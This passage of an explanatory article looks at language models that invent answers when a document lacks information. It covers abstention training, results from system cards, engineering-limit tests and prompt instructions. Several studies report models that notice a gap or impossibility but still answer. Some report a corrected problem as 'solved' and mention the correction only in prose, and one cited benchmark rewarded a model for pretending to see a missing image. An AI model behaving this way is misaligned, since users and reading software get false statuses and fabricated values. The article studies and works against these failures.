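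GPQA's graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. The abstention rate of DeepSeek's standard chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These questions were much harder for the models, which may have made it easier for them to act on their uncertainty. With the penalty at 100, GPT-4o still answered almost four fifths of the questions, even though the rule required 99% certainty.

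One reply from the same DeepSeek model shows how the failure can happen. The problem concerned two people's salaries and omitted the size of one person's raise. Under a penalty of 5, the model noted the ambiguity, concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply and even wrote it down in the required format. It then considered what it would say "if forced to choose", though nothing had forced it to, and submitted a wrong figure.

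Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed in training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, is RLVR with the same three-way score: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong one. Ordinary RLVR is the case where *λ* is zero. They first used the method to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model gave wrong answers about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained selectively, on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

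They next trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult competition mathematics, producing a separate version for each penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

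The first step is a bargain. A penalty of 1 removes nearly half of the wrong answers and costs less than one point of correct ones. The last step is expensive: raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 points of wrong answers and gives up 19 points of correct ones. Many of the abstentions at that level are false alarms, in which the model withholds an answer it could have found. On one logic puzzle that the unpenalised model solved every time, the version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of its attempts, sometimes one step from the solution. (The researchers also used the mathematics problems in the table to select which version of each model to report, so the figures may be slightly flattering.)

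Developers can recover some of the lost answers by retrying the questions a model abstains on. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each question to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next most cautious whenever the reply was "I don't know". Stopping before the unpenalised model gave 88.5% correct answers and 6.9% wrong ones, with an average of about one and a half attempts per question. Adding the unpenalised model at the end brought wrong answers back up to 10%, because it received the hardest questions and answered nearly all of them.

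A single model that adjusted to whatever penalty the prompt stated would be more convenient. The researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty at random and including it in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. Training had mostly taught it a single level of caution suited to the average penalty.

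### Stopping the model from giving up

The logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens and offers a way to prevent it. Its scoring gives 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value *c* for a safe alternative such as "I don't know". As with the penalty scheme, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold. Here the threshold is *c*, and a value of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4.

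If a model can solve a fifth of its training problems and receives a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, abstaining at first brings a higher reward than an attempt, which averages 0.2. Training therefore makes abstaining more common, and before long the model abstains nearly every time. It then produces hardly any successful solutions for training to reinforce, and Arora and colleagues prove that the updates shrink towards zero as one outcome becomes dominant. The model keeps abstaining even though it could have learned to solve many more of the problems.

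They demonstrated this with a small network that had to reach the goal in a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. When the reward for the safe square was 0.1, the network stopped using it. When the reward was 0.3 or more, the network quickly stopped heading for the goal. Only a reward of about 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, kept it doing some of both, and even then its progress soon stalled. Developers who use ordinary methods would have to find that narrow range again for every model and task.

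The solution, called GracefulRL, keeps the ranking of the three outcomes but changes the quantity that training maximises:

> (1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(probability of avoiding an error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that never succeeds therefore gets a very low score, however safe it is, so training keeps pushing it towards solving problems. The second term likewise penalizes a model that always makes errors and pushes it to make fewer.

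Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems. Each problem ended with one of five sentences, each with its own value of *c*, from 0 to 0.8. The sentences ranged from an instruction to be optimistic and always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." They tested the model on recent problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. With the most optimistic sentence, 79.1% of its answers were wrong. With the most cautious one, 8.9% were wrong, and the share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

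These figures imply that the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems under the optimistic setting and at most 17.8% under the cautious one, where it must have abstained on at least 73%. The cautious setting lost one correct answer for about every 23 wrong ones it avoided. In the earlier experiment, going from no penalty to a penalty of 10 lost about three correct answers for each wrong one avoided. The methods and penalties differ, but much of the contrast comes from how accurate the models were to begin with. The earlier model already got 88% right, so it could hardly abstain often without discarding correct answers, whereas this one got most problems wrong and had few correct answers to lose.

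Caution can even improve performance. In a version of Minesweeper, giving the model half a point for running out of turns without hitting a mine raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut losses to mines from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that a cautious player keeps reaching positions from which it can still win.

The AIME result is also encouraging for people who write prompts, since an ordinary sentence controlled how cautious the model was. This worked because training had paired each sentence with a different reward. Mohamadi's team had much less success with a similar idea, so how the model learns to connect the sentence with the reward seems to matter a great deal.

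Arora and colleagues used a sample of AbstentionBench to test whether a model that had learned to abstain on difficult mathematics would also abstain when information is missing. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic sentence to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590. This is promising but weak evidence, because about 45% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, and a model that abstained on every question would have an F1 of about 0.62. The two models also received different instructions, since every prompt to the trained model offered "I don't know" as a possible reply.

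A more basic limit is that both methods train on problems that have answers, so the model learns to detect its own inability to find one. In the encryption example, such a model might reply "I don't know". That is much better than "AES-256", but it doesn't tell the employee that the document is incomplete or that the supplier could fill the gap. Mohamadi and colleagues point to a complementary method, Abstain-R1 (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026). It comes much closer to teaching a model to flag missing information, because it rewards the model both for abstaining when the supplied information cannot settle a question and for correctly identifying what is missing.

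### How the models of late 2026 differ

Most of the commercial models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones behave differently. Developers publish their own test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. Some of these tests check whether a model points out that a file mentioned in the prompt isn't attached, or that it lacks a tool the prompt calls for, rather than inventing the file's contents or the tool's output.

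Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising the card's findings on this subject, lists how often the model handled such prompts honestly, next to the best result from any earlier Claude model.

| What was wrong with the prompt | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| It needed a tool the model didn't have | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 84.8% |
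| It relied on missing context | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) | 93.8% |
| It contained a false premise | 76.0% (Opus 4.6) | 80.0% |

According to the same summary, earlier models often made up a command and its result, as if they had run a program or queried a database. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. Failures with missing context fell from about one prompt in five to one in sixteen. Missing tools still caused failures in about one prompt in seven, and progress on false premises was much smaller.

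Later cards describe further improvement. Anthropic said in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the new model as less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. But when the model answered factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was about the same.

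So a model can get better at noticing that a file is missing while becoming more likely to guess at an obscure fact. A developer can't infer one from the other, and someone who mainly asks questions about documents should look for tests that use documents. Mythos Preview has fewer gaps in its knowledge than Opus 4.6, having answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with about 46%. But it still needs to notice when information is missing from the documents people give it.

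Other developers' models have also had trouble with missing inputs. The Decoder reported on a study in which researchers asked models about images they hadn't supplied. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, scored higher when the researchers didn't mention the missing image than when they told it to guess. The model would therefore have scored better on a benchmark by proceeding as if it could see the image. Reading its reasoning doesn't expose the problem either, because a description of an imaginary X-ray can look just like a description of a real one. OpenAI describes a more selective policy for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026: the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome.

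These results show that newer models fabricate less in such situations, but not which training stage caused the improvement. Anthropic's September card mentions extensive training after pretraining but gives no breakdown by stage, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cause was better examples, a reward for admitting that information is missing, or something else.

The tests are also easier than the employee's problem in one respect. When a prompt mentions an attachment that isn't there, the whole document is missing. The supplier's document is present and covers security, but it has a paragraph on storage where the encryption method should be. To flag that gap, a model has to recognise that "secure storage" does not answer the question.

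## Checking whether the model notices the gap

A model that replies "AES-256" when the supplier's document names no encryption method may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. An instruction to report missing information helps mainly when the model notices the gap.

You can find out which failure it is by giving the model the same case twice, in separate conversations so that one reply can't influence the other. The first time, the model gets the document and the full task, such as completing a security questionnaire. The second time, it gets the document and only this question: "Does this document name the method the supplier uses to encrypt stored data? Answer yes or no, and quote the sentence that names it." The quotation exposes a mistaken "yes", because the model has to either quote "secure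 storage", which doesn't name a method, or make up a sentence.

| Reply to the bare question | Reply to the full task | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method named | Flags the gap | None | Keep the prompt and check for false alarms |
| No method named | Gives a method | The model can see the gap but answers anyway | Tell it to report gaps and give it somewhere to do so, or ask the bare question first and pass on the result |
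| Method named | Gives a method | The model misses the gap | Define what counts as an answer, supply shorter passages or use a more capable model |
| Method named | Flags the gap | The flag may come from general caution | Read the reason the model gives, and repeat both questions |

The tester should then ask the model both questions again, using a complete document that includes the sentence "We encrypt all disks with AES-256." If the model still reports a gap, it is not detecting whether information is missing.

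Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, made the same division for AI agents that can call tools such as search engines. They asked each model which tools a task needed, then checked which ones it used. On 398 tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 correctly said so 94% of the time but went without one only 59% of the time. One version of Qwen3, an open model, said that no tool was necessary for 8% of these tasks, yet called none in 45% of them. The case in the last row of the table can therefore happen in practice, and good behaviour on the full task doesn't prove good judgement.

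The two failures seem to respond to different remedies. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two open reasoning models questions that lacked necessary information. Another language model checked their reasoning for signs that they had noticed the gap. The researchers then added an instruction to check first whether any necessary information was missing, and to say so if it was. Their figures imply the following split.

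| Model | Instruction | Missed the gap | Noticed it but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | None | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |

The instruction eliminated most cases where a model noticed the gap but answered anyway. It helped much less when the model had missed the gap. On complete questions, accuracy fell by about three percentage points, though the instruction also asked for the shortest possible answer, which may explain some of the drop.

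A small model may perform worse when given this kind of instruction. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, told a version of Gemma with about 2 billion parameters to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory ones. This was one prompt on one model, but it is a reason to keep the bare question in a separate conversation until tests show that combining it with the instruction is safe.

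### Beams beyond collapse, disks beyond bursting

Engineering problems allow an unusually clean test because a calculation can prove that a request is impossible. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on problems about steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. Two independent solvers computed each limit, and the problems set the load or speed a known amount above or below it, up to 30% for beams and 6% for disks. An impossible load or speed is a false premise rather than missing information, but the model faces the same choice between objecting and supplying a number.

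Each beam problem asked for four results. Three describe the beam itself and have correct values regardless of the stated load. The fourth is the bending moment that remains at the middle support after the load is removed, which doesn't exist if the beam has collapsed. The model had to end its reply with one machine-readable status for the whole problem, "solved" or "cannot solve". Nothing in the prompt indicated that some problems were impossible.

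| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Valid beams solved | Impossible disks rejected | Valid problems wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
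| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 |

Opus 5 solved every valid beam problem but rejected only one in 20 impossible ones. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because when the models were asked only for the limit, none had a median error above 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. Opus 5 still accepted beams loaded 10% and 30% beyond the point of collapse. Giving it a tool for running Python code made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

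Opus 5.5, by contrast, rejected every impossible beam and disk from the start, and in a finer test it rejected even those only 0.01% beyond the limit. Someone who uses that model for this kind of work may not need to rewrite the prompt, which is another reason to run the check first.

Valid problems matter in this test because a model can score well on the invalid ones by rejecting too much. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 invalid problems, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 valid ones and solved only two of the valid beam problems.

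Yang and Wang then ran the equivalent of the two-question check on 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. For the bare question, they kept the description but replaced the requested results with a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the disk could reach the stated speed without bursting. Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs when it had to give full answers, but rejected all 40 when it got only the bare question. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested only on the beams, accepted six of the 20 impossible ones in full answers and rejected all 20 when given the bare question. Neither model rejected any valid designs when given the bare question.

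The contrast is sharpest for the beams closest to the limit. Ten impossible beams exceeded it by 0.1% or less. Opus 5 rejected none of them in full answers but all ten when asked the bare question. It also passed every valid beam that was equally close to the limit. A model that had simply become more likely to reject any beam would have rejected some of those too.

Opus 5 can therefore judge feasibility but often doesn't act on that judgement in a full answer, which puts it in the second row of the first table. GPT-6-Luna is harder to place. When given the bare question, it no longer raised false alarms on disks but still accepted six of the 20 impossible ones, so it has some trouble with the judgement itself.

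### "Solved", with the objection in the text

For many of the accepted problems, the reply included an objection. In one case, the stated load factor was 2.211, but the beam would collapse at 1.701. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse value, but it still gave the bending moment for a beam at the point of collapse and returned the status "solved". A careful engineer would catch this on reading the reply, but software that reads only the status would pass on the bending moment.

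Yang and Wang sorted 74 such acceptances by Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 27, all from the two Opus models, the reply stated the violation or printed a limit below the stated value. Another 29 gave answers that fitted an altered problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at the middle support. The other 18 showed no sign that the model had compared the load or speed with the limit. The counts are approximate because they came from a text-matching program, whose labels matched those of a second language model on 83 of 94 sampled replies.

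Ambiguity in the altered beam problems accounts for some of the failures, but not most of them. The original text didn't specify which of two sections governs the strength at the middle support. Six of the beams are impossible whichever section governs, but Opus 5 rejected only one of those six. When the researchers added the correct rule to the text and said the data were exact, Opus 5 rejected five of the 20 beams, compared with none in a run of the original text at the same time. In 13 of the 15 replies that still accepted the problem, it said that the load was impossible.

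An earlier study by the same researchers, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), found this pattern in more varied problems. It tested 14 models on 30 flawed mechanics problems, each with a valid counterpart. Of the 90 replies that Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave to flawed problems, 12 failed to reject the problem. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. Five of those 11 mentioned the correction only in the prose, outside the fields that software would read.

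Three models failed in different ways on one problem in that study. A beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading that puts the end 2.84 mm lower than before. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact with the bed. Haiku 4.5 used the number without questioning it. A better place to report such flaws might have helped Fable 5.1. It would probably not have helped Sonnet 5, which examined the right evidence but misinterpreted it, as it did in 14 of the 30 flawed problems.

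A model filling in a security questionnaire might enter "AES-256" in the encryption field and add a note below the form that the document doesn't specify a method. If another program copies only the fields into a risk register, the warning is lost. The person checking the model should score what the next reader or program will receive, and record separately whether the model mentioned the gap anywhere.

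### Changing the answer format

With a single status for all four results, the model can't reject the impossible fourth result without also withholding three correct ones. The ordinary instruction was also vague about this case, asking for "cannot solve" only if the model could not give a valid answer. Yang and Wang tried two alternatives on the original beams. The first kept the single status but told the model to decline "if any requested quantity has no valid value". The second gave each of the four results its own status.

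Opus 5 rejected three of the 20 impossible beams under the ordinary instruction, ten under the reworded one and 14 with separate statuses, with no false alarms. In all 14, it declined only the impossible result and got the other three right. That is very close to flagging, and using separate statuses looks like an easy fix.

The improvement did not carry over reliably to new designs. With separate statuses, Opus 5 made four more rejections on beams than with the reworded single status, too few to rule out chance, and three fewer on disks. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on beams did not change, and GPT-6-Luna rejected fewer impossible disks. The first results came from the same beams on which Opus 5 had shown the problem, so they were a poor guide to how the format would perform on other designs.

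The results also contradicted the obvious explanation for the early success, that models accept impossible problems to avoid throwing away valid answers. If that were so, separate statuses should help little with disks, where rejection discards only one valid answer. Yang and Wang predicted that separate statuses would recover at most 35% of the disks Opus 5 missed, but the statuses recovered four out of five, as did the reworded instruction. Yang and Wang also predicted that under a single status, Opus 5 would reject fewer beams as the number of valid answers at stake rose from none to three. It rejected more, going from 14 of 20 to 18 of 20. Nobody has yet explained why separate statuses help when they do.

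Other changes to the reply made some models do worse on valid problems. In the earlier study, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four models they retested rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones. In the later study, a prompt that deducted nine points for a wrong answer led Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 to reject all 18 impossible disk problems without a false alarm, but Haiku 5.5 declined 16 of 20 valid beam problems under the same prompt.

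Supplying the result of the comparison worked far better. Yang and Wang gave each of the 40 impossible new designs to two models, in a prompt that included the correct limit and said whether the load or speed was above or below it. The models rejected the design in 79 of these 80 trials with a single status and in all 80 with separate ones. Opus 5 and Gemini still raised no false alarms, but GPT-6-Luna still rejected many valid disks. This suggests that users of models like Opus 5 could ask the bare question first, then include the model's answer in the full task. Yang and Wang did not test this arrangement, and a model's own answers will sometimes be wrong, unlike the statements they supplied, which came from their solvers and were always right.

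### Ambiguous questions and unsolvable mathematics

Models can fail to report a gap in the user's request in the same way. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models to answer 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have marked which questions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Separately, they asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Most models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging them, but when answering them, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time, and most did so less than 1% of the time.

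The difference is real, but the title overstates what the models knew. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 recognised only 15% of the ambiguous questions and correctly called 94% of the clear ones clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of ambiguous questions, but it also asked on 5.4% of clear ones, so its requests don't show that it noticed the ambiguity.

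The low rate of clarifying questions also makes the replies look slightly worse than they were. Under Su and Cardie's scoring, a reply that named both actors who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* would count as a plain answer, though it handles the ambiguity well. The models are also old by now, and the newest is GPT-4.1. Adding retrieved passages generally made the models even less likely to ask, a finding still worth checking on newer systems. A company that gives its model more documents could get more confident answers to questions that are just as unclear.

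With reasoning models, researchers can look for signs that the model noticed the gap before its final reply. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open models mathematics problems with missing or defective conditions. They told the models in the prompt to reply "I don't know" and explain why if a problem lacked sufficient information. On one test set, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. In some failures, the model invented an answer. In others, it kept going over the same reasoning until it reached its length limit, often after noting that something was missing.

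Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts partway through and told the model to answer at once. In more than half of the circular attempts, it correctly abstained at least once. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often identified the flaw. That request reveals that there is a flaw, so it tests whether the model can find one it has been told about.

They also gathered evidence without asking the model anything, by training simple classifiers to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones using the numbers inside the model as it worked. By the time the model finished working, most of the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. This shows that the information was present in the model, but it doesn't prove that the model was using it, since a classifier can pick up any difference that goes along with unanswerability.

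The researchers used the signal to insert a warning into the model's reasoning whenever a classifier detected a likely gap, and to end the reasoning early. Abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two points in both. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of commercial models can't use it. The bare question is a cruder substitute that works with any model.

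### What the bare question gives away

Asking a model whether a question is faulty hints that it is. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, put 1,000 faulty science questions to four models. When told only to answer, GPT-4 pointed out the fault in 35% of them. This rose to 49% when the prompt invited it to mention any issue that prevented an answer, and to 88% when the prompt asked directly whether the question had such an issue. Qwen2.5's rates were 11%, 40% and 95%. But every question in the test was faulty, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from the models recognizing faults and how much from the prompts making them suspicious.

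Valid cases, where nothing is missing, show whether the model notices the gap or reports one regardless. The encryption check needs only one to begin with, which is the same document with the missing sentence restored. The wording of the question also matters. "Is there a problem with this document?" encourages the model to find one, whereas "Does this document name the method?" can naturally be answered yes or no, much like Yang and Wang's question about whether a disk could reach a given speed.

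Asking what the document says is also safer than asking whether the model has enough information. Madiraju added unsupported statements to arithmetic problems. Told that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that it couldn't work out Jones's total in dollars because the problem contained no prices, but told that Jones sold each item for $3, it calculated $42 without comment. Four models flagged the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added statement was usable, like the price, than when it was useless. Accepting a price from the user is often reasonable. But if the employee writes "Given that they use AES-256, is our data safe?", a model asked whether it has enough information could say yes, even though the document still doesn't name an encryption method.

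Even a neutral question directs the model's attention to one fact. Nothing in a 40-row questionnaire singles out encryption, so a model that answers the question correctly may still miss the gap during the full task. The person running the check also has to know about the gap already, so the method can diagnose a known failure but can't be relied on to discover new ones.

Finally, one pair of replies is weak evidence, because the same model can answer differently each time. In three runs of the same prompt on the same 20 beams, Opus 5 rejected one, three and none. Testers should ask each question several times. Anyone comparing two prompts should also run them in the same period, as Yang and Wang did in their later experiments, so that a change in the service isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

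## Prompting for facts a document does not contain

The employee's first prompt might be the supplier's document followed by a single line:

> Complete the security questionnaire below for this supplier.

That line includes no instruction for questions the document doesn't answer, and a completed questionnaire normally has something in every row. Six more instructions can reduce the risk of fabrication. Each addresses one way the reply can go wrong, and in the order given here they make up the full prompt. They help most with a model that notices the information is missing but answers anyway.

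### Permission to report a gap

> If the document does not state what a question asks for, write "The document does not state this" and continue with the next question.

This makes reporting a gap part of the task. The last few words help keep the model from declining the whole questionnaire because of one gap. The suggested reply also makes clear that the document lacks the information, whereas "I don't know" could mean that the model hadn't understood the question.

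According to *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, giving a model explicit permission to admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information". The guide gives no figures to support this.

Kirichenko and colleagues gave this permission in the long system prompt that raised abstention recall on their benchmark. Much of the prompt dealt with other matters, such as stereotyping and the date of the model's training data. For questions without enough evidence, they told the model "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'". They told it to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, and to choose from a list of options only if it had enough information.

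Precision did not fall significantly, so the extra abstentions were mostly warranted. The paper plots the gain in recall but gives no number. The result may overstate how well the prompt works in general, because the situations the prompt describes are largely the ones the benchmark tests. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can make up for a model's poor reasoning about uncertainty.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, isolated the effect of telling models to abstain when the supplied passages did not contain enough information. Three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions from five supplied passages by filling in a form that let them choose "answer" or "abstain". One prompt told them to use only the passages, and another added the instruction to abstain.

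When no passage contained the answer, the rule made a large difference in only one case. On one dataset, it cut the share of these questions that Phi-4-mini answered from 26.7% to 1.0%. The other combinations of model and dataset were below 4% even without the rule. When the passages did contain the answer, the rule reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Slightly under half of the lost answers had been correct. Telling the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient mainly made them withhold more answers they could have given.

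Telling a model to admit when an answer is missing can also make it miss answers that are present, and the size of this loss varies from model to model. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in a very long text based on Balzac's novels and asked four commercial models about them. One version of the prompt told the model to admit it did not know when the text didn't contain the answer. This instruction raised GPT-5-mini's score for avoiding fabrication from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.5 points on avoiding fabrication and lost less than one point on finding stated facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed.

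Including an example of an unanswerable question in a prompt can make a model more reluctant to answer any question, even one the document answers. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a test on 13 models in which adding such an example produced 272 new abstentions on questions that the reports did answer. About three quarters of the lost answers had scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for quality without the example, and on average they were nearly as good as the answers the models kept.

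### Restriction to the document

> Use only the supplier's document. Do not fill a gap from general knowledge or from what other suppliers usually do.

A model that is allowed to report missing information may still fail to detect a gap because it can answer from what it learned in training, for example with "AES-256" when the question is about encryption. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use supplied passages, found that many models responded to insufficient evidence with plausible statements that the passages did not support. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a case in which a model used its own financial knowledge to make a calculation when it should have reported that it couldn't answer.

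The clearest evidence for this instruction comes from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026). Each question had three parts, and the reference material usually covered only one or two of them. In one case, a visa applicant asked whether they had to pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare was then free and whether their family was covered. One version of the material confirmed that the surcharge applied and that family members had the same entitlement as the applicant, but did not explain what the payment covered. The answer "Healthcare is free for all of you" would have been tempting but unsupported.

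Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence that began "Answer only from the reference material above" and another that told the model to point out any part the material did not cover. The rates fell to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also began withholding answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover, while Haiku withheld none.

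This pilot tested two fairly weak models on 30 cases, all written by one person. The added text combined the restriction with permission to report gaps, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But the effect was very large, and it came from two sentences that anyone can add to a prompt.

In the remaining errors, the models seldom added new facts but overstated those in the material. From "many job sites prohibit bots", a model concluded that bots were not allowed. Given that most university programmes required an English score of 6.5, a model wrote that the applicant needed 6.5.

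The supplier's document could invite the same mistake. Suppose the supplier sends a revised version in which only the paragraph on backups has changed:

> *Backups.* We back up customer data every night and keep each encrypted copy for 30 days at a second site.

A model that follows both instructions might now write "Data at rest: encrypted". Data at rest includes both the backups and the live records on the disks in the supplier's data centres, and the document still has only "secure storage" for the live records. The model would have used nothing from outside the document, but it would have stretched a true statement about backups to cover all stored data. An employee who remembered seeing the word "encrypted" might well accept the answer. The remaining instructions are mainly meant to prevent this error.

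### Quotation before analysis

> Before you answer a question, copy word for word any sentence in the document that bears on it. If there is none, write "No relevant quote".

The model continues a text that includes its own reply so far. If it has just copied "keep each encrypted copy for 30 days at a second site", the words "copy" and "second site" come right before the answer and make a general claim about encryption less natural. If it answers first, any quote it adds afterwards has to fit that answer.

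Anthropic recommends this order for documents of more than about 20,000 tokens. Its sample prompt instructs the model to find exact quotes in a privacy policy, or report that there are none, and to base its analysis only on the quotes. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, goes further by returning only passages copied from the papers. Its prompt forbids paraphrase and instructs the model to return an empty list if a paper contains nothing relevant. The system writes no answer of its own that could overstate the source, but readers have to work out what the passages mean.

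Most tests of quote-first prompts have measured accuracy on questions that have answers, and the gains are small or uneven. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered questions that required two facts from texts of up to a million characters. An instruction to cite evidence made no difference to their accuracy, but both scored close to 100% without it, so there was almost no room for improvement.

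*Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025) tested older models on a harder task, in which they had to tag the relevant lines of a long text before answering. On counting questions in texts of 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 44% to between 56% and 64%, depending on the order of the prompt. At 32,000 tokens, it went from 52% to between 44% and 52%. Each figure is based on 25 questions, so one answer changes it by four percentage points.

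None of these results shows that quoting first reduces fabrication when a fact is missing. The better reason to ask for quotes is that they make the reply easy to check. The employee can search the document for each quote in seconds, and a short program can do the same for a thousand questionnaires. This search will catch an invented quote but not a genuine one that doesn't support the answer, so the prompt needs further protection.

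### A status for every field

> For each question, give the quote, then a status, then the answer. The status is "stated" if the quote gives the answer, "inferred" if the answer follows from the quote by a step you can explain, and "not stated" otherwise. If a quote covers only part of a question, split the question and give each part its own status. Leave the answer blank if the status is "not stated".

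Many questionnaires are forms that software reads. The field for encryption might accept only "AES-128", "AES-256" or "other", and the software might reject a form if the field is empty. None of those values would be an honest answer for this supplier, so the model has to either enter a false one or return a form the software might reject, whatever the earlier instructions were.

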